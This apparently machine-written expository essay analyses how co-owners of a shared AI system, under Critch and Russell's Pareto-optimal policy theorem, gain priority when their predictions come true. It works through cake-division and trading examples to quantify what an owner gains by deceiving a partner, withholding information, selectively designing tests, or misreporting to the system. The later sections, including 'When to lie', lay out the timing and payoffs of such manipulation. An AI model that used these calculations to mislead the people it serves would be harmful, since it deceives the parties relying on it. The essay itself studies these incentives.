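# Incentives for co-owners of a shared AI system to manipulate each other's beliefs

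## Several owners, one AI system, different beliefs

Two or more parties may own a single AI system that acts for all of them. They might be members of a household with one robot, companies in a joint venture, or states that have signed a treaty. Such owners usually want different things, and they often disagree about the facts too. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) proved that when owners disagree about the facts, a policy that leaves no mutual gain unused must shift priority over time toward the owner whose predictions come true. An owner therefore benefits from being right, and may also benefit from a partner being wrong. An owner can sometimes cause a partner to be wrong by planting a false belief or withholding information the partner would want. Does shared ownership make this kind of manipulation worthwhile?

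An owner can gain by lying to a partner if the partner still believes the lie when the two agree on the system's policy, and if the system later observes something that bears on that belief. It is harder to say how large the gain is, or how often a partner who understands the incentive would still be fooled, and little has been written directly on either question. Filan (2020), interviewing Andrew Critch for a podcast on AI safety research, suggested that an AI system that rewarded people for what they knew would also reward "fooling others". Critch agreed, and added that his work on the theorem does not really address the problem.

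### Why share a system at all

The motive behind the theorem is to avoid a race to build AI systems. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI system together. If they cannot agree on what a joint system should do, each will build its own, and the competition will leave both with less time to make their systems safe. On a small scale, the same failure to agree leads to what Critch calls "domestic disputes between domestic robots". Critch and Russell add three cases in which people might share a system instead of owning separate ones: office software that a whole team controls, in place of a personal assistant for each member; a set of household robots that a family controls jointly; and a web-based security system that several companies or nations run together. They concede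 that any of these may be technically hard.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue more generally that when several parties cannot easily control one system together, each feels some pressure to develop the technology first to secure a say in how it is first used. They argue that a system that takes in the beliefs and values of several users relieves some of that pressure. They also expect a group of institutions to be less likely than a single one to accept a risk that only one of them thinks is worth taking. Their main reservation is that companies that share control may also collude, so antitrust law limits how closely they can cooperate.

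Some people propose a single international project to build superintelligence, which *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) mentions as one alternative to a race. Shared systems already exist on a smaller scale. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants in team workflows that must serve several people of different rank, and it tests 26 language models on such tasks. Even the best models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted. In the paper's formal model, each user has an externally set weight and the assistant maximises the weighted total. Users can differ in aims, authority and private information, but the formal model has no term for users who assign different probabilities to the same event.

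That is a large omission for owners of anything important. It is not clear that an objective probability exists for a war or a financial crisis in 2060, two examples from *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), and sensible people can differ about how likely such events are. States that negotiate over AI may differ in the same way. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that signatories may believe more or less strongly in the dangers and benefits of AI development, and that the terms they prefer will depend on both beliefs.

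### Utility, prior, policy

Critch and Russell describe each owner, whom they call a "principal", by a *utility function* and a *prior*. The utility function gives a number to every course the world might take, with higher numbers for courses the owner likes better. The prior is the set of probabilities the owner holds when the owners agree on what the system will do. The system receives *observations*, which are whatever reaches its sensors or other inputs, and takes actions. A *policy* is a rule for what the system does after each possible history of observations and actions, and it can include randomising.

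Formally, each owner's outlook is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step in a world that is only partly visible. The owners' models must have the same possible actions, possible observations and number of steps, because a single policy has to run in all of them. The models may differ in how actions change the world and how likely each observation is.

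An owner values a policy by its expected utility, which is the utility of each outcome times its probability under that owner's own prior, summed over all outcomes. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if any alternative that would raise one owner's expected utility would lower another's. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018), which gave the framework its name, stresses that the owners make this judgement before the system has taken any action. The timing matters because two people with different priors can both expect, beforehand, to come out ahead from an arrangement in which only one of them will.

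Critch gave Filan a practical reason for requiring Pareto optimality. Each party has a fallback, which is what it will do if the talks fail. A plan that misses a possible mutual gain might needlessly leave one party worse off than its fallback, and that party would then reject the plan. One referee, in the NeurIPS reviews of the 2018 paper, doubted that human owners would insist on Pareto optimality, since people often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours the other side. Pareto optimality is also a weak condition by itself. As Critch points out, a system that serves one owner and ignores the other is Pareto optimal, and no nation would agree to be the one ignored. The owners therefore have to bargain over how much each of them counts. This is expressed as a *priority weight*, the factor by which the system multiplies an owner's expected utility when it chooses an action.

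Critch and Russell also assume that the owners have common knowledge of one another's priors, meaning that each knows what the other believes, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. They further assume that the owners have finished learning from each other, so neither wants to revise their beliefs again. Their theorem therefore applies only after any persuasion is over. An owner who wanted to mislead a partner would do it earlier, during the talks. Critch and Russell leave that stage to future work, so their theorem neither describes successful deception nor rules it out.

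### Harsanyi's rule and the cake

The classical way to serve several people at once comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, restate his theorem of 1955. Suppose that every individual maximises expected utility, that society does so too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. For a system with two owners, the rule is to maximise

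w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the owners' utilities and the weights w₁ and w₂ never change. But Harsanyi's setting presupposes that everyone agrees on the probabilities in any given lottery. Gilboa and colleagues call this "rather restrictive", and much of what looks like a clash of values is, in their view, a difference of opinion about what will happen.

Critch and Russell use an example to show what goes wrong. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. It can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. A whole cake is worth 30 to the person who gets it, half a cake 20, and no cake 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that it will look red to the robot and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob believes the reverse. Each knows the other's preferences and beliefs.

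Under Harsanyi's rule with equal weights, the robot halves the cake and Alice and Bob get 20 each, because 20 + 20 is more than 30 + 0. It keeps halving the cake until one owner has more than two thirds of the total weight, and then it gives that owner everything. The colour makes no difference except in a tie.

Another policy gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, which is in effect a bet between them that the robot settles. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob, by his own prior, also expects 27. Both prefer this to a certain 20, so halving the cake was not Pareto optimal before the color was known.

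Critch and Russell do not calculate how a neutral observer would value this policy, but this can be worked out from their numbers. Let p be the probability of red under any single set of beliefs. Alice then gets 30p on average and Bob gets 30(1 − p). Their total is 30 whichever colour turns up, compared with the 54 they expect between them and the 40 they would get by halving the cake. Alice does at least as well as the 20 she would get from halving only if p is at least two thirds, and Bob only if p is at most one third. These conditions cannot both hold. If p lies between one third and two thirds, both do worse on average than if they had halved the cake.

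Gilboa and colleagues describe the same pattern in a duel. Two gentlemen agree to fight, each at least 85% sure that he will win. Each man values winning at 1, losing at -5 and calling off the duel at 0. Both prefer to fight, but only because their beliefs contradict each other. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society need not endorse a unanimous choice made for that reason. The owners of a shared system are choosing for themselves, so they are free to make such a choice. Still, the cake bet offers Alice 27 only because Bob expects green. If she thinks he is wrong, she benefits if he stays wrong, and if he had no firm view, she might be tempted to give him one.

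### Four kinds of manipulation

An owner who wants more than they would get by dealing honestly can try several methods, which are easy to confuse. The table gives an example of each, using the cake.

| Act | What Alice does | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a partner | Before the agreement, shows Bob a forged bakery order for a green cake | Bob's prior |
| Withholding information | Has seen the real order, for a red cake, and does not mention it | Bob's prior, which the truth would have changed |
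| Misreporting to the system | Tells whoever programs the robot that she is 60% sure of red, when she is 90% sure | The probabilities that the policy uses on her behalf |
| Tampering with the evidence | After the agreement, hangs a red lamp over the cake | The robot's observation |

Deceiving Bob and withholding information from him both leave him with a worse prior than he could have had, but withholding requires no false statement and is harder to prove. In his interview with Filan, Critch gives the example of a podcast host who knows that a recording service is careless with people's privacy, while the guest assumes that it is fine. The guest agrees to the recording and is harmed by the mistake later, although nobody has lied. In his 2017 paper, Critch suggests that owners might trade such knowledge, so that Alice could accept a lower priority weight in return for what Bob has observed.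 If owners can trade information this way, they have a reason not to give it away. Owners may also keep quiet about their own uncertainty. Critch and Krueger expect that some will want reassurance that nobody will exploit them for revealing a confusion or a misconception.

Misreporting means making false statements to the system, or to the body that sets its policy, and it need not change Bob's view of the cake. Critch lists the problem as open. An owner might overstate the value of their fallback to win a higher weight, or might report beliefs that exaggerate how much the system's decisions matter to them. The reward for accuracy could even help here. Another of the NeurIPS referees thought it did, because owners benefit from supplying a model that explains the observations well and so have no reason to supply one they do not believe. This is compatible with Critch's seemingly opposite concession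 to Filan, because the referee had in mind what an owner tells the system, and Filan what an owner tells other people. The same rule might reward Alice both for being honest with the robot and for misleading Bob. This does not settle whether the referee is right about the robot.

Tampering changes the world without changing anyone's prior. In the versions of the example by Critch and by Desai and colleagues, Alice and Bob disagree about how the robot's sensors will perceive the cake, and the sensor reading decides who eats it. Shining a red lamp on the cake would therefore work as well as having a red cake. The same problem arises wherever accuracy is rewarded. *Joint Scoring Rules*, a paper on getting advice from expert AI systems, starts from the observation that an adviser seeking predictive accuracy has an incentive to steer the decision-maker toward more predictable actions. Critch and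 Russell acknowledge that real owners continue to live in the environment where their system operates, but leave the consequences to later work.

One trick can serve more than one of these purposes. The forged order deceives Bob if he reads it before he agrees to the policy. The forgery is tampering if the robot reads it afterwards and treats it as evidence of the colour. If Bob can see what Alice reports to the robot's programmers, a false report may change his beliefs as well as the policy.

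## How the shared system comes to reward accurate prediction

### Fixed weights cannot settle a bet

Bob loses something by being wrong about the cake's colour only if how the robot treats him depends on the colour it sees, as it does under the bet from which he and Alice each expect 27. Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed priority weights can carry out this bet.

Such a robot ignores the colour except in a tie, so only the ties need checking. If Alice has exactly one third of the weight, halving the cake and giving Bob all of it produce the same weighted total. The robot might then halve a red cake and give Bob all of a green one, in which case Alice expects 18 and Bob 29. Alice can never get more than half a cake at this weight, so she cannot expect more than 20. At exactly two thirds, the same limit applies to Bob. Every fixed weighting therefore leaves at least one of them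 expecting less than 27.

### From a weighted sum to Bayes' rule

The proof of the general form of a Pareto optimal policy uses only basic facts about convex shapes and probabilities. It starts from the probability that each owner assigns to a complete course of events. This is the product of the chance of the starting state and, at every step, the chance of the observation given the state, the chance that the policy picks the action it does, and the chance of the next state given that action. Both owners know the policy, so they agree on its factor, but they may disagree about all the others.

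Now plot each policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility by her own prior on one axis and Bob's by his on the other. Critch and Russell assume that the system can draw a random number before it starts and use it to choose between two policies for good. Any point on the straight line between two achievable points is then achievable as well, so the achievable points fill a polygon without dents. A Pareto optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of that polygon. For any point on this edge there are weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative, for which the point maximises

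w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂],

where E₁ is an average taken with the first owner's probabilities and E₂ an average taken with the second owner's. This resembles Harsanyi's rule, but each utility comes with its owner's own beliefs, and the sum ranks whole policies instead of single actions. The converse also holds, with one technicality. If an owner's weight is zero, a policy can maximise the sum and still pass up a free chance to help that owner. Critch avoids the difficulty in his 2017 paper with a looser definition, under which a policy counts as Pareto optimal unless some other policy is better for both owners.

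The next step uses an imaginary coin, which Desai and colleagues describe most clearly. Suppose someone tosses the coin before the system starts, and it lands on Alice's side with probability w₁ and on Bob's with probability w₂. The world then works as the owner whose side came up believes, and only that owner's utility counts. The system never sees the result, so it faces an ordinary problem of acting under uncertainty. Its expected payoff in this imaginary problem is w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], the same sum as before, so a policy is Pareto optimal for the two owners exactly when it is the best policy for the imaginary problem.

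The solution to such problems is well known. At each step, the system should take the action with the highest expected payoff given what has happened so far, on the assumption that it will choose in the same way later. What has happened so far includes evidence about the coin. If the cake looks red, and Alice's model made red more likely than Bob's did, then the coin has probably landed on Alice's side. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it landed on owner j's side is proportional to

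wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations so far, given the actions so far).

Putting this into the expected payoff gives the theorem. At every step, a Pareto optimal system chooses the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(observations | actions) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations | actions) · E₂[U₂],

where both expectations now take account of the history and of the action under consideration. An owner's current weight is the starting weight times the probability that the owner's prior gave to the observations so far, given the actions. Only the ratio between the two weights matters. The phrase "given the actions" keeps the system's own choices out of the reckoning: an owner gains weight by foreseeing what the system would observe, and gains nothing by foreseeing what it would do.

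When the owners have the same beliefs, they assign the same probability to the observations, so the ratio never changes and Harsanyi's rule follows as a special case.

Under the formula, the system also judges how well an action serves Bob by Bob's own model of the world, updated on what the system has seen, rather than by a single best forecast for both owners. This matters a good deal for deceit, because a false belief can hurt its holder in two ways. He loses weight when his predictions fail, and the system uses his remaining weight on plans that rest on the false belief. For example, if Bob wrongly believes that a certain investment will pay, the system counts that investment as good for him and pursues it as far as his weight allows.

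In the cake example with equal starting weights, a red cake changes the weights from 50–50 to 90–10, because 0.5 × 0.9 is nine times 0.5 × 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, halving it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. Critch and Russell consider only the one bet, but the same calculation shows what the robot should do for every starting weight:

| Alice's starting weight | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
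|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 5% to 18% | Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 18% to 82% | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 82% to 95% | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 95% | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The policy of halving the cake whatever its colour appears nowhere in the table. Alice and Bob's beliefs are so far apart that the even bet is best for any starting weights from 18% to 82%. Any bargain within that range leads to the same policy, so their predictions matter more than their bargaining.

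Critch stresses that the shift in priority follows from Pareto optimality and is not a separate assumption. If a policy leaves out a bet that both owners would like, it misses a change from which both owners expect to gain. Whether owners should want such bets is a separate question. He also warns against taking the coin too literally. A system that follows the formula behaves as if it were finding out whose values are correct, but the colour of a cake is no evidence about whose values deserve priority. The coin is a calculating device that represents a bargain between the owners.

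### How fast the weights move

Critch gives an example in which Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the Horsemen appear, the weights become 82–18 in Alice's favour, because she gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.2. If the Horsemen don't appear, the weights become 89–11 in Bob's favour. Alice loses more weight if she is wrong than Bob does if he is wrong, because she was more confident.

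Most disagreements are milder, and the evidence on them comes in gradually. To follow the weights over many observations it helps to use the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of one owner's weight divided by the other's. Each observation then adds a fixed amount. Suppose that the system watches a long series of independent events, such as whether a shipment arrives on time, and that the true frequency is 0.6. Alice says 0.6 and Bob says 0.5. Each punctual shipment adds ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.182, to Alice's log-odds, and each late one subtracts ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.223. On average she gains

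0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.020

per shipment. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of Bob's forecast from the truth, a standard measure of how wrong a set of probabilities is. When both owners are wrong, the weights drift toward the one with the smaller divergence, at a rate equal to the difference.

Bob assigned a 50% probability to an event that happens 60% of the time. His error gives Alice an average gain of only 0.020 per shipment, but the gains accumulate. After 100 shipments, her log-odds will typically have risen by about 2, which turns equal weights into 88–12. After 200, the weights are near 98–2, and after 500 she outweighs Bob by more than 20,000 to one.

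Luck matters over shorter periods. Of 100 shipments, usually between 55 and 65 will arrive on time. Alice's weight is 98% if 65 arrive on time, but slightly under half if 55 do. Bob, whose forecast is worse, has about an 18% chance of being level or ahead after 100 shipments. Large disagreements are settled far sooner. If the cake really had a 90% chance of looking red, a single look at it would, on average, count in Alice's favor as much as 87 shipments.

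### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues built and tested a small system of this kind in 2018. They used FrozenLake, a grid world from OpenAI Gym, a library of test environments for learning algorithms. The robot moves north, south, east or west toward a goal square and can always observe its position. The researchers changed the environment to include two kinds of goal. Owner 1 gets utility when the robot reaches a goal marked 1, and believes that every move succeeds. Owner 2 gets utility when it reaches a goal marked 2, and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of failing and landing the robot on an unintended neighbouring square.

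The robot uses its belief about which owner's world it is in as the priority weight. Desai and colleagues found a policy using point-based value iteration, a method that works out good actions for a sample of possible beliefs, here 331. They then ran the policy in each owner's world.

In the first run the ice was not slippery, so Owner 1 was right. The robot first headed toward goal 2 in the top right corner. Owner 2 had given each move only a 0.8 probability of succeeding, so each success multiplied the odds in Owner 1's favour by 1.25. By frame 9 the robot had made eight successful moves in a row, which multiplied the odds by about 6 in total. It then turned downward and went to goal 1.

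In the second run the ice was slippery, and the robot slipped on its first move. Owner 1 had given this a probability of zero, so Owner 1's weight dropped to zero at once and the robot headed for goal 2. No later observation could have restored the weight, since zero times anything is zero. An owner who is certain of a belief loses all weight if an observation contradicts it, so persuading a partner to be certain of something false would do far more damage than persuading them to think it likely.

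Desai and colleagues also examined how the bet looks to the losing owner, who may be tempted to end the cooperation. At each point along the two runs, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times in the world as the losing owner believed it to be, and averaged the reward. In the slippery world, Owner 1 saw immediately that the robot would never reach goal 1. In the other run, Owner 2 expected a good chance of success until frame 9, when the robot turned away and the estimate fell sharply.

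The delay makes sense because Owner 2 believes there is a two-in-three chance of a slip within any five moves, and one slip would give Owner 2 all the weight. So Owner 2 kept expecting a recovery while the odds moved sixfold against them. These are two runs in one toy environment, with simulated owners who never revise their models. A human partner might read the eight successes as a warning. Still, the example shows how a misled owner could lose most of their influence before noticing anything was wrong, even with full knowledge of the policy and the current weights.

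### What the proof takes for granted

Critch and Russell slightly relax their assumption of common knowledge in a footnote, where they say that a "persistent disagreement" is enough if the system cannot somehow mediate it. The proof also takes the priors and utilities as given, whether or not they were reported honestly, but Critch expects that a real system would have to learn both.

The relevant prior is the one each owner holds when they agree on the policy. Suppose Bob discovers a week later that the bakery order for a green cake was forged. The policy is still based on his earlier expectation of a green cake until the owners agree to change it. Alice has little reason to agree, because she stands to win the bet.

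The owners also cannot correct, lobby or switch off the system once it starts. Critch and Russell note that real owners usually keep some control, and that a contract that settles bets works only if the signatories who lose still uphold it. If one owner can leave with half the hardware, that limits how much a partner can win, whether or not the partner was honest.

The theorem does not fully determine the policy either. In the table, if Alice's starting weight is exactly 9/11 (about 82%), the even bet and the policy that gives Alice 29 and Bob 18 score equally. Bob would refuse the second policy if he could get 20 by buying his own cake, but the formula does not rule it out. Critch lists this as a gap, because the weights pick out an edge of the polygon and the owners may need one particular point on it.

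### The same arithmetic in economics

Economists had worked on closely related problems for decades, although Critch and Russell do not cite them. Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, studied groups that must make a common decision under uncertainty and then share the payoff. Members may differ in risk tolerance, in the probabilities they assign, or both. He asked when such a group can act like one person, with a single utility function and a single set of probabilities. Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, had already solved a special case that unfolds over time. He found a rule for paying out dividends under which the group behaves like an individual whose probabilities combine those of the members.

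*Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) contains a worked example very similar to the cake example. Two partners, each with a utility equal to the logarithm of their money, will share a payoff after learning a number s between 0 and 1. One partner thinks all values are equally likely. The other thinks high values are more likely, with a probability density of 2s. Under one Pareto optimal contract, they divide the money in the ratio 1 to 2s, which is the ratio of the densities they gave to the number that came up. The partner who expected high numbers gets 64% if s is 0.9 and 17% if s is 0.1. The pair behave like one person who holds the average of their two beliefs.

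This is the theorem with a single observation and equal starting weights. The payoffs change more gradually than in the cake example, where the robot has only three ways to divide the cake and can give all of it to one owner. With logarithmic utility, each partner's share of the money equals their current weight, so the loser's share shrinks but reaches zero only if they had ruled the outcome out. How much a mistaken owner loses depends on the owners' utilities and the available actions, as well as on the weights.

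The comparison with a single person fails easily. If one of the two partners has a utility equal to the square root of their money, no single utility function and set of probabilities will describe the pair. Wilson thought that when members have different beliefs, the comparison held only if each member's share was a linear function of the total payoff. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) showed in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* that linear sharing is sufficient but not necessary. Critch and Russell's coin avoids this problem because it ties each owner's utility to that owner's model of the world and doesn't need one utility function that fits both.

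The long-run result comes from research on financial markets. Economists such as Milton Friedman had argued that markets weed out people who make bad decisions. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) investigated when this is true. They proved that in any Pareto optimal allocation, whether a consumer survives or dwindles to nothing depends only on beliefs and on the rate at which the consumer discounts the future. Attitudes to risk don't affect long-run survival.

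*Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, illustrates the mechanism with traders who have logarithmic utility and buy securities that each pay out in one of two states of the world. The traders are equally patient but disagree about how likely each state is. Every period, the ratio of any two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the state that occurred. The priority weights change by the same multiplication, and Blume and Easley conclude that "the market is a Bayesian learner". The market rewards accuracy even though nobody designed it to. The traders bet with each other because each expects to win, and wealth moves to those who predict more accurately.

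A patient trader can win out over a more accurate one. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, which is the logarithm of the trader's discount factor minus the divergence of their beliefs from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest one eventually loses their share of the wealth. For the earlier event with a true frequency of 0.6, suppose that Alice, who says 0.6, values next period at 0.95 of this one, while Bob, who says 0.5, values it at 0.98. Alice's index is −0.051 and Bob's is −0.040, so Bob ends up with all the wealth despite his worse forecast. Something similar can happen in a shared system. Alice's weight would still rise, but she values the distant future so much less than Bob does that a system maximising the weighted sum would eventually decide in Bob's favour.

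An owner whose beliefs are wrong can still win if the partner's beliefs are further from the truth. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture on Blume and Easley's work, simulates this with two people who start with equal weights and receive shares of a fixed income over 100 periods, in 10,000 simulated histories. One believes that a random number drawn each period is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the other believes that it tends to be high. The first person's final share averaged 100% when the first belief was true and 0% when the second was true. In a third version, a fair coin decided each period which of the two distributions to use, so each belief was right about half the time. The first person still finished with 92% on average, because the uniform distribution was closer to the mixture. If two beliefs are equally far from the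 truth, as with forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 for an event that happens half the time, each person's share keeps swinging between almost nothing and almost everything.

These results depend on *complete markets*, in which people can trade on every contingency. Blume and Easley found that more accurate traders may not prevail in incomplete markets. A shared system falls between the two cases. Its policy can respond to anything it observes, so the owners can bet on all of that, but a disagreement about something the system will never observe does not change the weights. A lie about such a thing would not take any weight from the victim, but it could still lead the system to serve the victim badly, because the system plans for each owner using that owner's beliefs.

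*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats one agent as a weighted combination of several. One way to combine their probabilities is to pick a member at random, according to the weights, and draw from that member's distribution, as the imaginary coin does. In the main alternative, the logarithmic pool, any member with some weight can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. The random draw allows no such veto, so an owner who is certain that something will not happen cannot stop the coin-based system from preparing for it. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) is closer to Wilson's work. It describes a procedure that leads players to share a catastrophic loss efficiently, and extends the analysis to players who assess the probabilities differently. The basic version assumes that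 the players have common knowledge of everything that affects the payoffs, which is as demanding as Critch and Russell's assumption.

People can disagree because they have different information or because they interpret the same evidence differently. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), in which language models place wagers on their predictions, analyzes equilibrium separately for each case. An owner who withholds information from a partner creates a difference in information, a case on which economics has few results. Blume and Easley deliberately left out the sharing of information between traders. They wrote in 2008 that there was "simply little to say" about markets where some traders know more than others. The best result they could cite was an elaborate example by Mailath and Sandroni, in which better-informed traders drive less-informed ones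 out of the market under some conditions.

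## What an owner gains by misleading a partner before the agreement

In the cake example, Bob sincerely expects green. Suppose instead that he has no firm view, that Alice can change his belief before they agree on the robot's policy, and that he does not suspect her. Critch and his co-authors do not calculate what this would be worth to her, so the figures below come from applying their rule to their numbers.

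### Alice's cake for each belief she could give Bob

The starting weights are still equal and Alice's own probability of red is still 0.9, while Bob's probability of red when they sign is q. A whole cake is worth 30 and half a cake 20, so the robot gives one owner the whole cake only if that owner's current weight is more than twice the other's. If the cake is red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is 0.9 to q, so Alice gets the whole cake when q is below 0.45. If the cake is green, the ratio is 0.1 to 1 − q, so Bob gets the whole cake when q is below 0.8 and Alice gets it when q is above 0.95. Otherwise, each owner gets half.

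| Bob's probability of red | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob's average, by Alice's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 3 |
| 0.45 to 0.8 | Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 21 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | Half each | Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Above 0.95 | Half each | All to Alice | 21 | 18 |

Suppose Bob starts with a 0.5 probability that the cake is red. If Alice says nothing, she expects 18. If she shows him her real evidence for red and he comes to share her view, she expects 20. If she forges a bakery order for a green cake and this lowers his probability of red below 0.45, she expects 27. By her own probabilities, Bob then gets 3 on average, instead of the 20 he would have got if she had been honest. He loses 17 while she gains only 7, because one whole cake is worth less than two halves.

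Bob has no complaint when he signs. If the forged order brings his probability to 0.1, he expects 27 from the bet, as in the original example. The formula includes the probability he gave to the observation but not how he arrived at it, so Alice earns as much from a disagreement she created by deceiving him as from a sincere one.

Alice gains from lying only if she shifts Bob's belief far enough. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.46 gains her nothing, while moving it to 0.44 gains her 9. At 0.44, though, Bob expects only 16.8 from the bet, and he would refuse it if he could have half a cake for certain. He would prefer the bet only if q were below one third. Alice can also gain a little by exaggerating the truth. If she makes Bob more than 95% sure that the cake will be red, he agrees to give her all of it if it is green, which he thinks is unlikely, and she expects 21.

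In the 2020 interview, Filan made his remark about "fooling others" after he and Critch had compared a shared AI system with the stock market. Filan thought the market was a fairly stable institution. Critch objected that it concentrates resources in institutions that predict well and leaves out people without such an institution behind them. When Filan pointed out that people who know little can buy an index fund, Critch answered that this would not make them billionaires. Filan then suggested that an AI system that literally rewarded knowledge would reward insider trading as well as deceit, and that this would not be stable. Critch agreed, but said that the paper barely covers the unfairness of bet settling. Neither estimated how much an owner might gain by deceit. In the cake example the gain is 7, about a third of what Alice gets by being honest.

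### How the gain depends on the owners' weights

That figure holds for equal starting weights and changes considerably with other weights. The next table shows what Alice expects if she persuades Bob of her own view, leaves him at 0.5, or lies and moves him to 0.1.

| Alice's starting weight | Honest persuasion | Silence | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| 30% | 0 | 18 | 27 |
| 50% | 20 | 18 | 27 |
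| 60% | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| 75% | 30 | 29 | 27 |

In this example, Alice has the most to gain from deceiving Bob when she is the junior partner. With 20% of the weight, she gets nothing unless Bob is badly wrong. She would hardly sign such an agreement, so she might need to lie to make it worth signing. With 60%, Bob's indecision is enough to get her the even bet, and lying adds nothing. With 75%, she does best if Bob agrees with her, because she then gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and a bet would only put some of it at risk.

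Some of these jumps occur because the robot can divide the cake in only three ways, and they disappear when the owners are dividing money, which can be split in any ratio. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses a market in which everyone follows the Kelly rule, staking whatever maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. The market price is then the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Wealth moves between bettors exactly as the priority weights do, as in the securities market described earlier.

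Suppose Alice and Bob are the only bettors and have equal wealth. If Bob gives red a probability of 0.5, the price of red is 0.7. Alice ends up with 64% of the money if the cake is red and 17% if it is green, which is as good to her as getting 56% for certain. If she persuades Bob of her own view, they have nothing to bet on and each keeps 50%. If she lowers his probability of red to 0.1, the bet is as good to her as getting 72% for certain.

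Silence is now better than honesty, whereas with the cake and equal weights honesty was better by 2. More generally, when owners have logarithmic utility, as in the money example, Alice's gain in expected log wealth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the market price from her own belief. This is zero when Bob agrees with her and positive when he doesn't, so she gains from his errors in either direction. Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that bettors take the price as given, so nobody in their market tries to influence what anyone else believes.

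### Withholding information and selling it

An owner who profits from disagreement also has reason to avoid fair tests. *Slow persuasion* (2019), a paper on gradually giving information to someone with a different prior, notes that the persuader expects the listener's belief to move toward the persuader's own. This implies that Alice should expect honest evidence about the cake to move Bob's belief toward hers, on average, and so to shrink the bet.

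An owner can also choose evidence that is honest but selective. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) study a sender who decides how informative a public test will be but cannot falsify the result. They give conditions under which the sender gains for almost every pair of priors, even when the sender could gain nothing if both sides had the same prior.

In the cake example, suppose Alice arranges for a baker to phone both owners one time in four if the cake is red and never if it is green. Both owners know this. If the phone rings, they both know that the cake is red, and the robot will halve it. If it doesn't ring, that is weak evidence of green. Bob's probability of red falls from 0.5 to 0.43 and Alice's from 0.9 to 0.87, which is just enough to produce the even bet. Alice expects 24.75 overall, close to the 27 she would get from the forgery, even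 though nobody has said anything false. If Bob could insist on a guaranteed half, the baker would have to call slightly more than half the time when the cake was red, so that not getting a call would lower Bob's probability of red to below one third. Alice would then expect about 22.5.

Critch proposes that owners trade information for priority weight, which would need a procedure. He suggests that each owner could state their beliefs as a function of the other's, and that a fixed-point theorem could then be used to pick a pair of beliefs consistent with both functions. There may be several such pairs, and he leaves open how to choose among them.

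The money example has room for such a trade, with Alice as the seller. If Bob stays at 0.5, then by Alice's probabilities his position is worth as much as getting 39% of the money for certain, and hers is worth as much as getting 56%. The other 5% is the cost of the risk they are taking. If she told him what she knows in return for a starting weight between 56% and 61%, both would be better off by her probabilities.

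Bob does not see it that way beforehand. At 0.5, he values his side of the bet at 55% of the money, so he will accept a lower weight only if he already suspects that Alice knows something important. A market in information would give Alice another reason to lie. If Bob gave her 58% of the weight in return for a forged order, and the order lowered his estimate to 0.1, her position would be worth 76% instead of 72%.

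Critch told Filan that he would like the institutions governing powerful AI to have mechanisms for sharing what they know and starting on equal terms, perhaps with a small reward for those who knew more to begin with. But disclosure can end a deal. In Critch's example of the careless recording service, the guest might have stayed away if he had known the facts. Critch describes this as a trade-off between fairness and cooperation, and an owner who keeps quiet about a partner's mistake could claim to be protecting cooperation.

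### When to lie

The weights depend only on the beliefs the owners hold when they fix the policy, so Alice has to mislead Bob before then to benefit. If she misleads him afterwards, the robot still divides the cake as agreed.

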